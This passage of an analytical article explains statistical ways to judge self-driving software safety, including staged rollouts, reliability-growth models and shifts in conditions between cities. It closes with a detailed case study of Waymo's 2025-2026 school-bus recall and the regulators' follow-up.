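This comparison partly avoids the need to count pedestrians nobody has labelled. Suppose that during a trial the old version finds 200 real pedestrians that the new one misses, and the new version finds 300 that the old one misses. The new version has then missed 100 fewer people, however many both missed. With 500 disagreements, a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The trial can therefore show whether the new version is better than the old one, but not whether either is good enough. It also can't show what happens once the new version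 drives, because other people will then react to its decisions.

### Releasing to a few cars first

After the trial run, a company can install the new version on a small part of its fleet and extend it to more cars as safe miles accumulate. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini model this practice mathematically in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021). They examine how much confidence a period of limited, accident-free operation gives in the safety of the next period, and conclude that the cautious approach is sound under the right conditions.

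A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose engineers believe with probability $P$ that the failure rate is practically zero, and otherwise know nothing about it. After $n$ miles without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next $m$ miles is at most

$$\max_q \frac{(1-P)(1-q)^n\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^m\bigr]}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^n},$$

where $q$ is the failure rate per mile if the belief is wrong. The formula searches for the most awkward value of $q$, one low enough to have stayed hidden so far and high enough to cause trouble soon. For $P$ = 90%, it gives these limits.

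| Length of the next stage | Greatest chance of a failure in it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the miles driven so far | 0.4% |
| As many miles as so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times as many | 7.3% |

With no miles driven, the limit would be 10%. Confidence about the near future is therefore much easier to justify than confidence about the life of the fleet, and a company that expands in small steps only ever needs confidence about the near future. Although the small steps don't make the software safer, they make any failure more likely to happen while few cars run the new version, and the company can then stop expanding.

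As with conservative Bayesian inference, the result depends on the starting belief. It also depends on the next stage resembling the last. An update or a move to a new city makes the next stage different, so the company has to argue that the change did no harm or begin again with small steps.

Waymo's return to freeways in 2026 seems to have followed the moderate answer. The company had restricted freeway driving after problems with construction zones, among others. It began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June, according to an NHTSA recall report (2026). The new version can't have built up much of a driverless freeway record in those nine days of restrictions, so the decision to resume presumably rested on tests and on the record of earlier versions.

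### Extrapolating from earlier repairs

Reliability-growth models offer another way to use the miles of earlier versions. They come from conventional software and assume that each failure reveals a fault, which engineers then try to repair, so that failures gradually become rarer. In one of them, the Musa-Okumoto model, every failure and repair lowers the failure rate by the same proportion:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0\,e^{-\theta k}$$

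Here $\lambda_0$ is the initial failure rate, $k$ the number of failures so far, and $\theta$ the effect of each repair. If a car starts with one failure per 1,000 miles and $\theta$ is 0.01, it will have one per about 2,700 miles after a hundred repairs.

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's test driving in California, which included 528 disengagements, when the person behind the wheel took over from the software. Waymo had reported monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points in that month's miles. After each disengagement, every model predicted the distance to the next, and the researchers compared the predictions with what followed. Most models consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated the distance. Correcting them for their past errors removed much of this bias and brought their predictions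 closer together. By the end of the data, the corrected models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

That forecast was reasonably good for planning more tests, but it can't establish that the latest update performs as well as the trend predicts, because a departure from the trend shows up only at the next failure. A test fleet with a disengagement every few thousand miles would reveal a problem quickly, but if an event should occur only once in 100 million miles, a much worse version could run in every car for months before a failure exposed it. Zhao and colleagues say that growth models are unsuitable for deciding whether a car meets such a requirement, though the models may help to form the starting belief for a Bayesian calculation.

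### The same software in a different street

A detector's overall miss rate can change without a software update. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day, 1% on dry nights and 3% on wet nights. In a sunny city where these conditions account for 90%, 9% and 1% of encounters, it misses 0.21% overall. In a northern city where the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%, it misses 0.76%, more than three times the rate. The rate can also rise within one city between June and December, because more people walk home in the dark in winter.

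If a new city changes only the mix of conditions, engineers can predict the effect by measuring the new mix and reweighting the old results. They can't if the city contains something the old results don't cover, such as snowbanks that hide people up to the waist. In the SMIRK experiment, the number of misses added by the anomaly check rose from 20 to 2,762, apparently just because the simulated figures changed. The sets of images may have differed in other ways, and a simulated figure is a crude stand-in for a person.

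Crash records also show differences between cities, such as the gap IIHS found between Phoenix and San Francisco. But they mix different streets, human drivers and software versions, so they don't show how much the detector contributed to those differences.

A company has to count late detections separately for each city to notice that the rate is higher in a new one. Suppose that 20 cars from the earlier fleet of 500, which has a limit of one late detection per 100,000 kilometres, move to a city where the rate is three times as high. Over 100 days, the whole fleet would be expected to record 108 late detections instead of 100, a rise too small to notice. The 20 cars would be expected to record about 12 instead of 4, and if the rate had not changed, a count of 12 or more would occur by chance only about one time in 1,100. Pedestrians in the new city would still be exposed to the higher rate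 during those 100 days, but a rise in out-of-distribution alarms or a small labelled sample from the first week could reveal the problem earlier.

If a driving condition exposes a weakness, the company can stop its cars from driving in that condition before it has a fix. Waymo did this after finding that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. It had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 as an interim remedy, while the final one was still in development, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026).

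### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's school bus recall concerns a software update that made its cars worse and another that was meant to fix them. Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report safety defects. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features did not cause the defect until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

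By Waymo's account, the fault lay in prediction and the decision to move, not in detection. Waymo states that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional. The account is plausible, since the cars first slowed or stopped for the buses, but NHTSA has not confirmed it. It also gives the strict answer some support, because engineers changed one part of the software and an existing feature began to misbehave.

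Waymo says its field monitoring found the first known event, which happened on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company released a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

A staged release of the August version would probably not have revealed the problem. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within 51 days, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the cars had run the new version for two weeks, the chance of their getting no citations would have been about 85%. Counting passes that were not cited would have raised the chance of finding the problem, but only if someone at Waymo was looking for them.

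Violations continued after the repair. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports 20 by 5 December, with the last citation issued after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. Education Week (2026) reports 23 by late January.

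One of the later incidents, on 12 January, had a different cause, at least in part. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The agent's answer was wrong, but the car's question suggests that its software had not determined whether the signals were on, which is a matter of perception. Fixing the rule about obstructing buses would not have prevented this. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that NTSB investigators later added an incident from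 25 March.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times, the agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished the repair. Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. In December 2025 its chief safety officer said the previous month's updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

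A majority of incidents after the repair would not by itself show that the repair failed, because the second period was longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty version in mid-September and the end of the repair, and another 19 passed by the end of March, while the fleet was growing. At an unchanged rate, more than twice as many incidents would fall in the second period as in the first, so most could have come after the repair even if it had halved the rate.

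The Austin counts suggest an improvement of about that size. The district documented 19 incidents in roughly the first three months of the school year and four in the next two. At the earlier pace, allowing for the holidays, about nine would have been expected in those two months. If the rate had not changed, four or fewer would occur by chance about one time in 18. NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the repair, which the Austin counts don't show, so its total presumably includes later incidents, other cities or Waymo's own records. The Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is hidden in the public filing.

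Whatever the rate, the repair did not end the violations. By early 2026, Philip Koopman, the UL 4600 contributor, had already concluded that the recall did not fully fix the problem. Waymo's clean record since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the car. If Waymo has changed its software again or retrained its remote agents since the November repair, those changes may explain the clean record, and it would remain unclear whether the repair worked.

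Waymo could settle most of this by publishing, for each software version since August 2025, how many stopped school buses its cars met, how many they passed, and why. Outsiders could check some of those figures, because Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its school buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The cameras also record human drivers, so outsiders could use the footage to test the claim that Waymo's cars do better. To show with 95% confidence that a version passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with that version and no violations.

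NHTSA can demand such figures, and the query is meant to find out what caused the later incidents. The NTSB's findings may take longer. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* estimates 12 to 24 months for the final report, which means 2027 or early 2028. By then the cars will probably be running different software.
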